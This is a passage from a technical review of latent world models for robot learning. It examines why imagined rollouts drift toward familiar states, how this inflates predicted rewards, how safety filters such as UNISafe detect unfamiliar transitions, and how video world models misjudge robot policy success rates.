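A model can also contract because its training barely penalises contraction. Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) make this argument in *LeHami* about world models that predict the encoder's codes for future pictures without a decoder. They train on eight-step predictions. A model that shrinks differences between states by 1 per cent per step retains 92 per cent of them after eight steps, but only about 60 per cent after 50. The RSSM's KL term scores one-step predictions, so it should penalise slow contraction even less.

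Their experiments measured contraction directly in simulated pendulums, a mass on a spring, two orbiting bodies and a cart with a pole. Three kinds of predictor used the same encoder and latent state: an ordinary feedforward network, a transformer, and a predictor based on equations from mechanics that preserve volume in the latent space. They divided the distance between rollouts from different starts by the distance between the codes of the corresponding real pictures. A ratio below 1 means the rollouts move too close together.

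After 30 to 70 steps, the transformer's ratio was between 0.63 and 0.92, depending on the environment. Rollouts from the transformer and the feedforward network contracted in all five environments, while those from the volume-preserving predictor did not merge. The first two models have neither a GRU nor the RSSM's KL term, so latent rollouts can contract without either.

This does not yet show the attractor effect, because the rollouts started from ordinary test pictures rather than unfamiliar ones, and they could move closer together without moving toward well-supported regions. Contraction accounted for about 80 per cent of the two ordinary predictors' position error for the mass on a spring, but in the other environments the error came mainly from losing track of the real movement. Rollouts from an existing model with the same type of transformer but its own latent state did not contract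 at all, although their error grew too. The type of predictor alone therefore doesn't determine whether rollouts contract.

### Why a joint-angle model might diverge instead

Gaps in the training data allow a model to be wrong about unfamiliar states, but they don't determine the direction of the error. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* analyses a case where either the real system or the learned one has an attractor that the other lacks. The two systems behave differently in the long run when started in that attractor's basin, and the paper proves that the resulting error is proportional to the basin's volume. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, trace failures in unseen conditions to a mismatch between the models' structure and that of physical systems. They report that correcting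 the mismatch allows accurate predictions of new kinds of behaviour without retraining. If they are right, two models trained on the same data can extrapolate differently because of their designs.

The proprioceptive ensemble in *Biased Dreams* differs from the RSSM in ways that would make divergence more likely. It receives the exact joint angles and velocities from the simulator, so input noise does not flatten the slopes it learns. Models of this type commonly predict the change in each variable and add it to the current value, so wrong predictions can push a joint angle further from its normal range at every step. They usually have nothing like the GRU's weighted average to keep the values bounded.

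Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider separated some of these differences by training the same types of world model on both pictures and physical variables. They used DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, a model that predicts future latent states without a decoder, on three simple control tasks. Each model predicted up to 100 steps from recorded actions, and the researchers compared the predicted latent states with those the model inferred from the real observations. Predictions became less accurate over time with both kinds of input, but faster with pictures.

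They also passed the physical variables through fixed, reversible transformations that mixed the numbers without losing information. From this test and the comparison with pictures, they identified two recurring causes of failure: inaccurate velocities and the difficulty of learning dynamics through a nonlinear view of the state.

However, their measure doesn't distinguish contraction from other errors. It is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the real latent states that the predictions explain. If the predictions are correct except that every deviation from the average is 20 per cent too small, $R^2$ is still $1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$. A low score could come from a rollout that converges, diverges, or is at the wrong point in its cycle.

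### Experiments that could separate the causes

A useful experiment would change one part of the RSSM at a time and test each version for a false pull toward familiar states, using fixed actions to rule out the policy as the cause. Starting the rollouts from pairs of unfamiliar positions would also let researchers measure contraction as Yalovetzky and colleagues did.

Researchers should measure the drift in latent space rather than in decoded pictures. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that decoders usually learn from latent states corrected by real observations, but must then decode states from free-running rollouts. A decoder might therefore draw an ordinary cheetah for an unusual latent state, making the drift look stronger than it is.

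The possible causes make different predictions about how the drift would respond:

| Change to the RSSM | If noisy latent states cause the drift | If the GRU causes it | If one-step training causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the random variation in the latent states during training | Stronger | Little change | Little change |
| Draw consecutive states together, using later pictures | Weaker | Little change | Little change |
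| Replace the GRU with a network that does not average its memory | Little change | Weaker | Little change |
| Train on errors over 50-step rollouts | Weaker | Little change | Weaker |

Several causes may act together. If so, more than one change would weaken the drift, and how much each change weakens it would be more informative than whether it does.

*Supervised Learning for Dynamical System Learning* (2015) corrects the bias from noisy inputs with instrumental regression, which uses an additional variable that is related to the true state but not to the error in its measurement. Earlier observations can serve as this variable. In the example with a constant state, the previous reading has a covariance of 1 with both the current reading and the next one, so the ratio of these covariances gives the correct slope of 1 instead of 0.8. Researchers could also use this correction to test whether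 noise causes the contraction, by fitting a local linear model to an RSSM's latent states with and without it. If noise is the cause, the corrected model should contract much less.

The easiest experiment is to repeat Becker and Neumann's linear example and calculate the eigenvalues of the learned matrix. The state in that example has a variance of about 1. If the filtering model used the noisy observations as its latent states, attenuation would multiply the true matrix by about $1/1.025$ and lower the eigenvalues' absolute value from 0.995 to about 0.97. A state would then keep about 23 per cent of its size over 50 steps instead of 78 per cent. The real filter combines several observations, so the shrinkage should be smaller, but it should grow with more observation noise. Learned eigenvalues with absolute values of 0.995 or more would count against attenuation as an explanation.

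## Overestimated rewards, missed hazards and misjudged policies

Dreamer's policy learns from predicted rewards, so drift in a latent rollout affects the policy only if it changes those rewards. To find out whether it does, Berger and colleagues calculated a signed discrepancy at each step of a rollout:

$$d_t = r_t^{\text{pred}} - r_t^{\text{sim}}.$$

Here $r_t^{\text{pred}}$ is the reward the model predicts, and $r_t^{\text{sim}}$ is the reward the simulator returns for the same actions. A positive value means the model overestimates the reward.

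Each setting had 5,000 samples per time step, from all 1,000 random starts in each of the five training runs. The model predicted rewards accurately in posterior-informed rollouts but systematically overestimated them in closed-loop prior rollouts, the kind on which Dreamer trains its policy. The Gaussian and categorical versions of the RSSM behaved alike.

The starts were random, so the result covers both ordinary and rare situations, but Berger and colleagues don't report the discrepancy separately for familiar and unfamiliar starts. That breakdown would be useful because the overestimate should be larger after unfamiliar starts if the attractor effect causes it.

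### Why familiar states might earn high rewards

Berger and colleagues propose that rollouts drift toward regions where the body performs well. This is plausible because the share of competent movement in the training data probably grew as the agent improved. If a million environment steps means a million simulator steps, each training run contained about 1,000 episodes of standard length. The world model was trained on sequences drawn uniformly from all the episodes so far. If the cheetah ran well from episode 300 onward, about 70 per cent of the final data would show good running. An imagined cheetah that drifts toward common states would then drift toward high rewards.

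This link between the data and the rewards is an inference. Berger and colleagues write only that familiar regions "appear to coincide" with good performance, and they did not measure the rewards there. They could check the link by plotting each state's recorded reward against the number of training states near it.

In the one-dimensional example of the attractor effect, the same drift can make the model overestimate or underestimate the total reward, depending on where the reward is highest. The real state stays at 5, while the predicted state shrinks by a fifth at every step toward the training data at zero. Suppose the reward falls linearly from 1 at zero to 0 at 5. Over ten steps, the real system receives no reward, but the model predicts a total of 6.4. If the reward instead rises linearly from 0 at zero to 1 at 5, the real system receives 10 over the same ten steps, but the model predicts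 only 3.6.

Berger and colleagues limit their explanation to tasks with dense rewards, where the agent receives a reward at almost every step. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a distant goal, most familiar states carry no reward, and drift toward them could make the predicted reward too low.

### Exploited errors and falling bodies

The policy could also cause the overestimate. Model exploitation occurs when a policy comes to favour actions whose rewards the model overestimates, which can happen even if the model's errors are zero on average. Suppose ten actions are each worth 5, and the model's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 6.5 on average, so a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will usually earn less than predicted. Dreamer is vulnerable to this because its optimiser changes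 the policy to raise the predicted rewards, whether or not the actual rewards also rise.

Two features of the study limit how much the policy's exploitation of model errors can explain. The agent kept trying its policy in the simulator, so the training data would have included cases where exploiting an error earned less reward than predicted. The posterior-informed rollouts used the same policy and predicted rewards accurately, so the policy can't have gained much from errors in single predictions. It could still have learned sequences of actions for which prediction errors add up over many steps.

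Another possible cause is the comparison with the simulator, where the real body replays the actions and cannot react. This tends to make the imagined rewards look too high, because a badly timed push can slow a cheetah that is running well much more than it can speed it up. Suppose the imagined cheetah earns 0.9 per step, and the real one would also earn 0.9 if the policy could respond to real pictures. If the real cheetah trips during the replay and earns only 0.3, the comparison shows an error of 0.6, even though the model correctly predicted how well the policy would perform.

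The accurate posterior-informed rollouts do not rule this out. In those rollouts, real images keep the latent state from drifting and also let the policy choose actions that suit the real body, so the comparison removes both possible causes at once.

Berger and colleagues' open-loop prior rollouts could help separate two explanations for the overestimated rewards. The policy chose the actions for these rollouts while it was receiving real pictures, so only the real body had feedback. If missing feedback explains the overestimate, the imagined body should now do worse than the real one, and the discrepancy should become negative. If latent rollouts drift back to running almost regardless of the actions, the predicted rewards should stay high. Berger and colleagues do not report rewards for these rollouts.

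A more decisive test would change the training data. A researcher could train the world model mostly on recordings of a cheetah that lies on its back, and then start rollouts from the few states in which it runs well. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Model trained mostly on good running | Model trained mostly on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Drift toward familiar states | Predicted rewards too high | Predicted rewards too low |
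| Policy exploits model errors | Too high | Too high |
| Real body falls during the replay | Too high | Too high |

The test needs a competent policy from another source, because with a poor policy the real cheetah would soon fall too, and there would be no high reward for the model to underestimate. The first few steps would be the most informative, because once the imagined cheetah has fallen, the policy chooses actions for a fallen body, and these soon make the real cheetah fall.

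### When optimism changes the policy

Reward errors do harm when they favour some actions over others. Overestimating every action's reward by the same amount does little harm, because the ranking of actions stays the same. Suppose a cheetah's cautious gait earns 0.8 per step and never leads to a fall, for a total of 40 over 50 steps. A faster gait earns 0.9 per step, but in 30 per cent of rollouts the cheetah falls halfway through and earns nothing more, so the average total is about 38. If the model wrongly predicts that a fallen cheetah is running again after 5 steps, the predicted average for the faster gait rises to about 44, and the policy learns that gait even though it causes falls and earns less.

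In online training, the agent would then fall in the simulator, and those falls would enter the training data. An agent that learns only from fixed recordings never gets this correction.

Berger and colleagues suggest that optimistic rewards may distort policy learning, but they did not test whether their agents learned worse policies as a result. Their curves cover 50 steps, while the first Dreamer trained its policy on 15-step rollouts and used a separate network to estimate later rewards. The overestimate in the first 15 steps therefore matters most for training, along with any error that this network learns from it.

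### An imagined car that escapes a hazard

For a safety system, a false recovery means the model wrongly predicts a way out of danger. Seo and colleagues give an example in their study of UNISafe, a safety filter that uses a latent world model. A simulated car moves at constant speed and can only steer. It must avoid a circular zone and a rectangular zone, but the training data contain no examples of the car entering the rectangle. When the world model predicts the outcome of actions that lead into the rectangle, the imagined car jumps to a safe place outside it.

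This resembles the attractor effect because the prediction returns to familiar states while the real car stays in danger. However, the return happens in a single jump, and the paper shows only one such rollout.

A safety filter lets another policy control the robot and takes over when the robot is about to reach a state from which it can't avoid failure. To identify these states, the filter learns a safety value $V$ from the world model's predictions:

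$$V(z_t) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z_t),\; \max_{a_t} V(\hat z_{t+1})\Big\}.$$

The margin $\ell$ is negative when the latent state $z_t$ is a known failure. Here $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted next state, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1. Taking the minimum keeps the lowest margin along a path, and taking the maximum means that the robot is assumed to choose its safest available action. In the car example, this calculation gives the wrong result because the predicted path through the rectangle contains no failure.

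UNISafe therefore also treats uncertain predictions as failures. If $u_t$ is the uncertainty of the transition that led to the current state and $\epsilon$ is a threshold, the margin becomes

$$\min\{\ell(z_t),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u_t)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The margin is now negative if the state is a known failure or if the uncertainty exceeds the threshold.

As in *Biased Dreams*, the uncertainty comes from an ensemble whose predictors output normal distributions, but Seo and colleagues measure the disagreement differently. They take the entropy of the average of these distributions and subtract the average entropy of the individual ones. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so the subtraction removes randomness that all the predictors expect and leaves their disagreement. They use a version called Rényi entropy because it has an exact formula for mixtures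 of normal distributions. For two one-dimensional predictions with means $d$ apart and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the result is

$$u = \log 2 - \log\!\big(1 + e^{-d^2/4\sigma^2}\big).$$

This is zero if the means are equal, about 0.38 if they are two standard deviations apart, and never more than 0.69.

### What the conformal threshold guarantees

Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to limit how often a given kind of error occurs. For example, with 99 held-out trajectories of 100 steps each and both of the method's tolerances set to 5 per cent, they would set aside the 5 highest uncertainties in each trajectory and record the highest that remains. The threshold would be the 95th smallest of the 99 recorded values.

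With a probability of at least 95 per cent, a new trajectory from the same distribution will then have at least 95 per cent of its steps below the threshold. The method therefore guarantees recall on familiar data. The filter will classify most familiar transitions as familiar, which limits how often it intervenes unnecessarily.

The guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar transitions, because Seo and colleagues have no labelled examples of them. They acknowledge this limit, and that the guarantee does not make the whole safety filter reliable. The guarantee would hold even if the uncertainty estimates were replaced with random numbers, which would be useless for detecting hazards. Experiments are needed to show whether the filter catches unfamiliar hazards.

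### Results with the car and the robot arm

In one experiment with the car, Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 1,000 trajectories that never entered the danger zone. They knew the car's exact equations of motion, so they could calculate which states were safe and check the filter's classifications against the results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe states and on unsafe states.

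| Uncertainty measure | Safe states classified correctly | Unsafe states classified correctly | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement (UNISafe) | 93% | 95% | 0.94 |
| Variance of the ensemble's mean predictions | 88% | 97% | 0.93 |
| Density of latent state and action | 98% | 87% | 0.92 |
| Largest variance that any predictor outputs | 78% | 88% | 0.83 |
| Density of latent state alone | 99% | 56% | 0.77 |

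The last row is the most relevant to the attractor effect. Its measure, which checks whether a predicted latent state is common in the training data, missed 44 per cent of the unsafe states. Seo and colleagues explain that world models often produce familiar-looking predictions from unfamiliar inputs. If the imagined car has jumped out of the danger zone, its new latent state is common in the training data, so the measure doesn't flag it. Adding the action to the density estimate raised the balanced accuracy to 0.92, close to the score for ensemble disagreement. Most of the improvement therefore comes from measuring the transition instead of the resulting state.

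The filter's performance also depended on its threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states caught from 95 to 43 per cent, while lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states recognised from 93 to 85 per cent.

In the next, harder task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. A DreamerV3 agent controlled the arm, and the world model learned from 3,000 of its trajectories, both safe and unsafe. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 random starts.

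| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Share filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Known failures only, blind to uncertainty | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
| Trained only on successful recordings | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 14% |
| UNISafe | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |
| UNISafe with the variance of mean predictions | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 51% |

UNISafe had a failure rate of 0.20, compared with 0.30 for the filter that ignored uncertainty. Only part of this gain came from completing more tasks safely, since the share of unfinished tasks also rose by 7 percentage points. The variant in the last row had a failure rate 2 points lower than UNISafe's, but with 1,000 starts that gap could easily be chance, and the variant left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. Two existing methods that make offline learning more cautious without measuring uncertainty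 did worse, with failure rates of 0.33 and 0.41.

Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower and place them on top without knocking it over. The world model learned from 720 trajectories: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements that never touched the tower. In a demonstration with a person controlling the arm, UNISafe allowed careful tilting and pulling but intervened when the person attempted erratic movements. The researchers then replayed 50 action sequences that had previously made the tower collapse. Fewer replays ended in failure with UNISafe than with the filter that ignored uncertainty. The replays don't measure how often the filter interrupts safe play, because every sequence had originally ended in a collapse.

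### Why disagreement worked for UNISafe

These results fit those of *Biased Dreams* because UNISafe flags the transition at which the model leaves familiar states. When the car enters the unseen rectangle, the predictors disagree because they have no data on what happens next. One step later the imagined car is back on open ground and they agree again. Berger and colleagues also observed high disagreement at unfamiliar starts that quickly fell. UNISafe's safety value keeps the worst moment on a path, so later agreement can't cancel the early warning.

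UNISafe also depends less on long rollouts while the robot is running. The encoder receives a real image at every step, and the filter checks the safety value only one predicted step ahead. This is close to a posterior-informed rollout, in which Berger and colleagues found that errors stayed small or shrank. Longer predictions matter mainly during training, when the low value of an uncertain transition spreads back to the states that lead to it.

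The method could still miss a rollout that moves away from familiar states gradually, through many transitions that each stay just below the threshold. It could also miss a hazard that the encoder maps onto a familiar code, since nothing would then cause the predictors to disagree. Like other scores based on disagreement, it would not detect the errors that grow in rollouts from familiar states. Seo and colleagues warn that predictions can be wrong in familiar regions, and they assume that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state.

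### Testing robot policies inside a learned simulator

Engineers also use world models to test finished policies, because tests on real robots are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials. In the simulated tests, the policy usually acts in a closed loop, responding to the images that the world model predicts. A person or another AI model then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded. These world models generate video and differ from the RSSM in many ways, but they could make a similar mistake by showing a familiar success where the real robot would fail.

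Many studies report measures that can't reveal such a bias. *WorldEval* (2025) uses two common ones. The Pearson correlation measures how closely predicted and real success rates follow a straight line. The mean maximum rank violation measures how badly the model misorders policies. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in success rate between that policy and any other that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these values across policies. If a world model overestimated every policy's success rate by exactly 20 percentage points, the correlation would still be 1 and the rank violation 0, the best possible scores.

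High correlations are therefore good evidence that a simulator can compare policies, but not that its success rates are right. *PlayWorld* (2026), which trains a world model on a robot's undirected play, reports a correlation of 0.88 with real success rates. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for a model that also learns how attempts fail, based on six policies and 540 matched trials. Ma and colleagues had people score predicted rollouts from 0 to 3, but on their scale a false success and a false failure get the same score if the videos are of similar quality.

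Some studies do report the direction of the error:

| World model | Compared with | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Quevedo and colleagues | Conventional simulator | Too low for the familiar policy, too high for noisy versions of it |
| Gemini Robotics Team | Real robots | Too low |
| *Persistent Robot World Models*, both models | Real robots | Too high |
| *DreamTrue*, baseline models | Conventional simulator | Too high, mainly for low success rates |
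| *PrimeSim*, comparison model | Conventional simulator | Too low for the best policies |

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) report the most detailed results in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*. They tested OpenVLA, a policy that turns pictures and written instructions into robot actions, on four groups of tasks in the LIBERO simulator. The world model, whose training data included some of OpenVLA's own trials, predicted success rates of 0.69, 0.56, 0.28 and 0.16, while the true rates in LIBERO were 0.91, 0.72, 0.56 and 0.47.

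Quevedo and colleagues then added random noise to OpenVLA's actions. At the lowest noise level, the world model predicted a success rate of 0.50, but the true rate was 0.09. At higher levels, it predicted 0.28 when the true rate was 0.06, and 0.12 when the true rate was 0. They conclude that the model is more likely to hallucinate success when the actions are unfamiliar.

With the four task groups weighted equally, the lowest noise level reduced the true success rate from about 0.67 to 0.09. The predicted rate was about 0.42 without noise and 0.50 with it, a difference well within the reported error. The model ranked the three noisy policies correctly, but its predictions barely reflected the damage noise did to the original policy. The model may have replaced slightly wrong movements with the usual ones, which would resemble drift toward familiar behaviour. It may also have been too insensitive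 to small differences between actions, regardless of the training data.

### Overestimates without exploitation or replay

These tests avoid both rival explanations for the high rewards in *Biased Dreams*. OpenVLA did not train inside the world model, so it could not have learned to exploit the model's errors. It also received feedback in both LIBERO and the world model, instead of replaying a fixed list of actions.

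*DreamTrue* (2026) provides a second case. Four policies supplied 240 action sequences for two-armed tasks, and each world model predicted the outcome of those fixed sequences. Because the imagined robot can't react to its own mistakes, an ordinary error should usually make it fail more often. The baseline models nevertheless predicted too many successes, and their videos showed completed tasks after failed grasps. The line that best fits their predictions is

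$$\text{predicted success} = 0.919 \times \text{real success} + 0.087.$$

The overestimate of a policy's success rate is about 9 percentage points for a policy that always fails, 5 points for one that succeeds half the time, and almost nothing for one that always succeeds. After additional training to make predictions follow the robot's actions more closely, the average absolute error fell from 12.9 to 7.1 points and the overall bias almost disappeared.

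*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that tasks were easier inside its world model than in reality, both with and without the paper's proposed extra training. This evidence is weaker because each combination of task and policy had only five real trials.

### Policies that did worse in the model

The largest study with real robots, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025), found the opposite error. It compared a video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies. The model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also underestimated the success of the team's best policy in scenes with new backgrounds, toys or objects to handle, so unfamiliar scenes don't always make a video model overestimate success.

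*PrimeSim* (2026) reports a similar error for its comparison model. Three policies with true success rates of 79, 82 and 85 per cent did 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points worse inside that model. In the paper's own world model, all eight policies scored within 7 points of their true rates.

A likely reason for these low estimates is that a good policy has more successes that a faulty prediction can turn into failures. This can happen when an object vanishes or changes shape as the gripper closes. Quevedo and colleagues show an orange that disappears during a rollout, and the Gemini Robotics Team shows an object that appears from nowhere. Both report that contact with objects is hard to predict. The direction of the overall error may then depend on whether a model more often predicts failure for attempts that would succeed or success for attempts that would fail.

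The judge can add its own errors. Quevedo and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and found that it rarely mistook a failure for a success in recorded trials. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) checked its automated judge on 48 real robot episodes, half of them successes. But a judge that works on real recordings may still misread generated videos, which contain distortions that recordings don't.

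None of these studies traced the models' errors to a drift toward familiar states. Researchers could test for drift by taking rollouts in which the model predicts success but the real robot failed, and measuring, frame by frame, how close the model's internal codes are to those of successful training episodes. If drift caused the error, the codes should move toward the successful episodes after the point where the real robot failed. Researchers could also train the same model on different proportions of successful and failed attempts. Drift should produce more false successes if successes dominate the data, and more false failures if failures do.

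The direction of the error matters most when engineers use a learned simulator to search for dangerous behaviour. The Gemini Robotics Team edited pictures to add hazards, then looked for unsafe actions in the predicted videos. In one video, the robot reached for a block and touched a person's hand, and in another it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team recreated these scenes with real props and observed the same unsafe behaviour. This confirms that the hazards in the videos were real, but it doesn't establish how many others the model missed. If a world model replaces a dangerous outcome with a familiar safe one, engineers won't see a hazard to recreate.

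## Whether other kinds of world model behave the same way

Berger and colleagues studied only small RSSMs and call for research on other latent models. How far the attractor effect extends depends on whether learned models, in new situations, predict by following a rule that also holds outside the training data or by copying the closest training example.

Suppose a model's training videos show balls that roll at either 1 or 4 metres per second, and the model then receives pictures of a ball rolling at 2. It could continue the motion in three ways that would all look normal. If it has learned that the balls roll at a constant speed, it will predict 2. If it copies the nearest training example, it will slow the ball down to 1, and if it uses the average training speed, it will speed the ball up to 2.5.

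### Copying the nearest case

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment much like this one in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They made simple videos of coloured balls with a physics simulator, so they knew the correct speed in every frame. Their video model combines a fixed autoencoder, which compresses the video into latent codes, with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until it has the codes of a complete video. The model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the ball's speed, and generated the rest of a 32-frame video.

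For balls in steady motion, a model trained on 3 million videos had an average speed error of 0.012 when the speeds and sizes were within the training range. This is close to the error of 0.010 from measuring speed in the simulator's own videos. Outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427. Larger models and more videos from the same range did not reliably reduce this error. For one medium-sized model, it was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. The autoencoder could compress and restore the videos accurately, so the failure came from the part that predicts motion.

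The direction of the error is more relevant to the attractor effect. Kang and colleagues trained a model only on speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, then tested it on speeds in between. The model tended to copy known cases rather than interpolate, so the generated balls sped up or slowed down toward one of the two training ranges. When the researchers narrowed the gap, the model interpolated and predicted most of the missing speeds correctly. Adding a few speeds in the middle of the gap also helped, even when the total number of videos stayed the same.

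The training case that a model treats as nearest may not be the physically nearest one. Another model learned from fast balls, with speeds of 2.5 to 4.0, that rolled in both directions. When given a slow ball rolling to the right, it sometimes reversed the ball's direction. For a ball moving right at 1.0, the closest rightward training velocity differs by 1.5 and the closest leftward one by 3.5, so matching the closest velocity would not explain the reversal. Kang and colleagues also trained models on red balls and blue squares and tested them on blue balls and red squares. The shape changed to match the colour in all 1,400 tests. In similar comparisons, the models preserved colour over size, size over speed, and speed over shape.

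The speed experiment meets both conditions of the attractor effect, because the predicted motion moves toward a well-supported region while the real ball keeps its speed. But this model generates all the frames together, so the error does not build up through a chain of predictions as it does in an RSSM. Kang and colleagues also did not measure uncertainty. Their models' predictions seem to shift toward the closest case, whereas the rollouts in *Biased Dreams* shifted toward the most common movement. Training a model on many fast balls and few slow ones would help separate the effects of closeness and frequency.

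### Generators that return a fixed value

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, looked for the same behaviour in three existing video generators. They compared two explanations of how a generator might fail when a user requests an unusual physical value $\theta$, such as very strong gravity:

$$\hat\theta = \min(\theta,\ \theta_{\text{edge}}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat\theta = \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0.$$

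$\hat\theta$ is the value in the generated video. In the left formula, the generator stops at $\theta_{\text{edge}}$, the nearest common value. In the right formula, it moves toward a single default $\theta_0$, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the request. For example, if a user requests a gravity of 25 m/s² when the common range ends at 15 and the default is 9.8, the left formula gives 15, and the right formula gives about 12.8 with $\alpha = 0.2$.

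Neither formula fitted the results. The researchers gave each generator a picture and a text prompt that described the physics, then calculated the gravity from the motion in the video. In one generator, CogVideoX, the result depended mainly on the seed, the number that determines the starting noise. Gravity was about 11.4 m/s² with one seed for every requested value between 5 and 15, and about 7.1 with another. In tests with a bouncing ball, two generators produced an almost perfect bounce whatever bounciness the prompt specified.

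These results are limited to older generators, and 10 of the 18 combinations of generator and physical property produced no measurable motion. A generator may also handle motion correctly but fail to connect it with a word such as "Jupiter". Khanbayov and Kurban could check this with only one generator, which accepted a second picture from later in the fall instead of relying on text. Its videos still didn't match the intended gravity, and the measurable ones showed almost no fall.

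Comparing videos from several seeds would help detect the error in gravity, which varied between 7.1 and 11.4. It would help much less with the bouncing ball, because all the measurable videos had nearly the same wrong bounce.

### New objects and new actions

A world model for an agent also has to predict the effects of actions. In *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a separate video model for each of eight simulated tasks, then changed one feature of each task, such as the number of cubes. The table shows the squared error (×1,000) in the moving parts of the picture for five of the tasks.

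| Task | Feature that changed | Familiar version | Unfamiliar version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push cubes | Number of cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| Move a two-part arm | Goal region | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| Pour water | Amount of water | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| Move a cloth | Size of the cloth | 63.7 | 93.7 |
| Move a seven-joint arm | Size of the workspace | 13.5 | 53.8 |

The models performed well under some changes, so an unfamiliar situation does not always lead to a large error. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the task. Cubes on a table move in simple ways, whereas an arm with seven joints can take many positions that never appeared in training.

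Some of the mistakes resemble a return to familiar scenes. In tests with unfamiliar arrangements or numbers of cubes, a cube occasionally vanished, and the pouring videos showed plausible but wrong amounts of water. If the model copied the nearest training case, it should show too much water when the cup holds less than in training, and too little when it holds more. Xue and colleagues single out too little water as the error, which fits only the second prediction. Objects also vanish in generated videos for other reasons, so these mistakes are weak evidence of a pull toward familiar scenes.

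### Three kinds of hallucination

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter model that largely follows Dreamer 4. Their model is closer to an RSSM because it predicts one frame at a time and feeds its predictions back in. They first trained and froze a tokenizer, made up of an encoder and a decoder, which compresses each frame into a code of 4,096 numbers. A transformer then predicts the next code from earlier codes and actions.

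Their dataset, MMBench2, has 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including walking, moving objects, navigating mazes and playing Atari games. They trained on 200 of the tasks and kept 10 to test on new environments. The recordings include expert play, random actions, deliberately disturbed expert actions and human play, so they cover more kinds of behaviour than expert recordings alone would.

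Hansen and Wang divide hallucinations into three kinds according to the part of the model that fails:

- A perceptual hallucination happens in the tokenizer, before the model predicts anything. In one example, the tokenizer reconstructed an unfamiliar maze with the agent and the goal in the right places, but with the walls of a different maze from the training data.
- An action-marginalized hallucination happens when the prediction hardly depends on the action. The video looks plausible, but the agent can't control it. To detect this, Hansen and Wang shuffled the actions among sequences and checked whether the prediction error rose by at least 10 per cent.
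- A scene-diverging hallucination happens during a longer rollout, when the model predicts an impossible event. In the game Pong, for example, the ball jumped back into play after a player had scored.

The maze and the Pong ball both resemble a return to familiar situations. The maze error comes from nearest-case copying in the tokenizer, so every later prediction uses the wrong walls. The jumping ball looks more like an attractor, since play with a moving ball is presumably more common in the data than the moment after a point. But Hansen and Wang did not measure whether latent states move toward common training states, so these examples don't establish the attractor effect.

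To measure perceptual errors, they used the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which is higher for more accurate pictures. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{1}{\text{mean squared error}}\right).$$

The tokenizer's PSNR was 38.3 decibels (dB) on ten tasks from the training set and 17.3 dB on the ten new tasks, which correspond to typical pixel errors of about 1 and 14 per cent of the brightness range, respectively. A planner that starts from a picture as inaccurate as those from the new tasks has little chance of predicting the right outcome, however good the transition model is.

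### Three warning signals

Hansen and Wang derived three warning signals from the world model itself, without training an ensemble. Let $\hat z$ be the predicted next latent state, $E$ the encoder and $D$ the decoder.

The round-trip residual measures how much the latent state changes when the model decodes it into a picture and encodes that picture again:

$$u_r = \|\hat z - E(D(\hat z))\|.$$

The transformer makes a prediction by starting from noise and removing it in several small steps, and at each step it estimates the final latent state. Flow instability, $u_f$, is high if that estimate is still changing in the second half of the steps.

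The variance across seeds, $u_s$, measures how much the predicted latent states differ with different starting noise but the same past frames and action. Hansen and Wang treat this as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but it should also include aleatoric uncertainty, because a good model of a random environment would predict different outcomes for different seeds even with unlimited training data.

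All three signals tend to be higher in scenes with a lot of motion, so Hansen and Wang divided each one by $m$, the typical change in the latent state from one frame to the next. They tested the normalized signals on about 9,000 new 24-frame recordings from the 200 training tasks. Each rollout's score was its PSNR minus the PSNR of a baseline that repeats the last real frame. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with this score, so rollouts with higher signals were usually worse.

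Part of this correlation may come from the calculation itself, which Hansen and Wang do not discuss. In an invented example, the model predicts a quiet scene and a busy scene equally well, and the warning signal is the same before the division:

| | Quiet scene | Busy scene |
|---|---|---|
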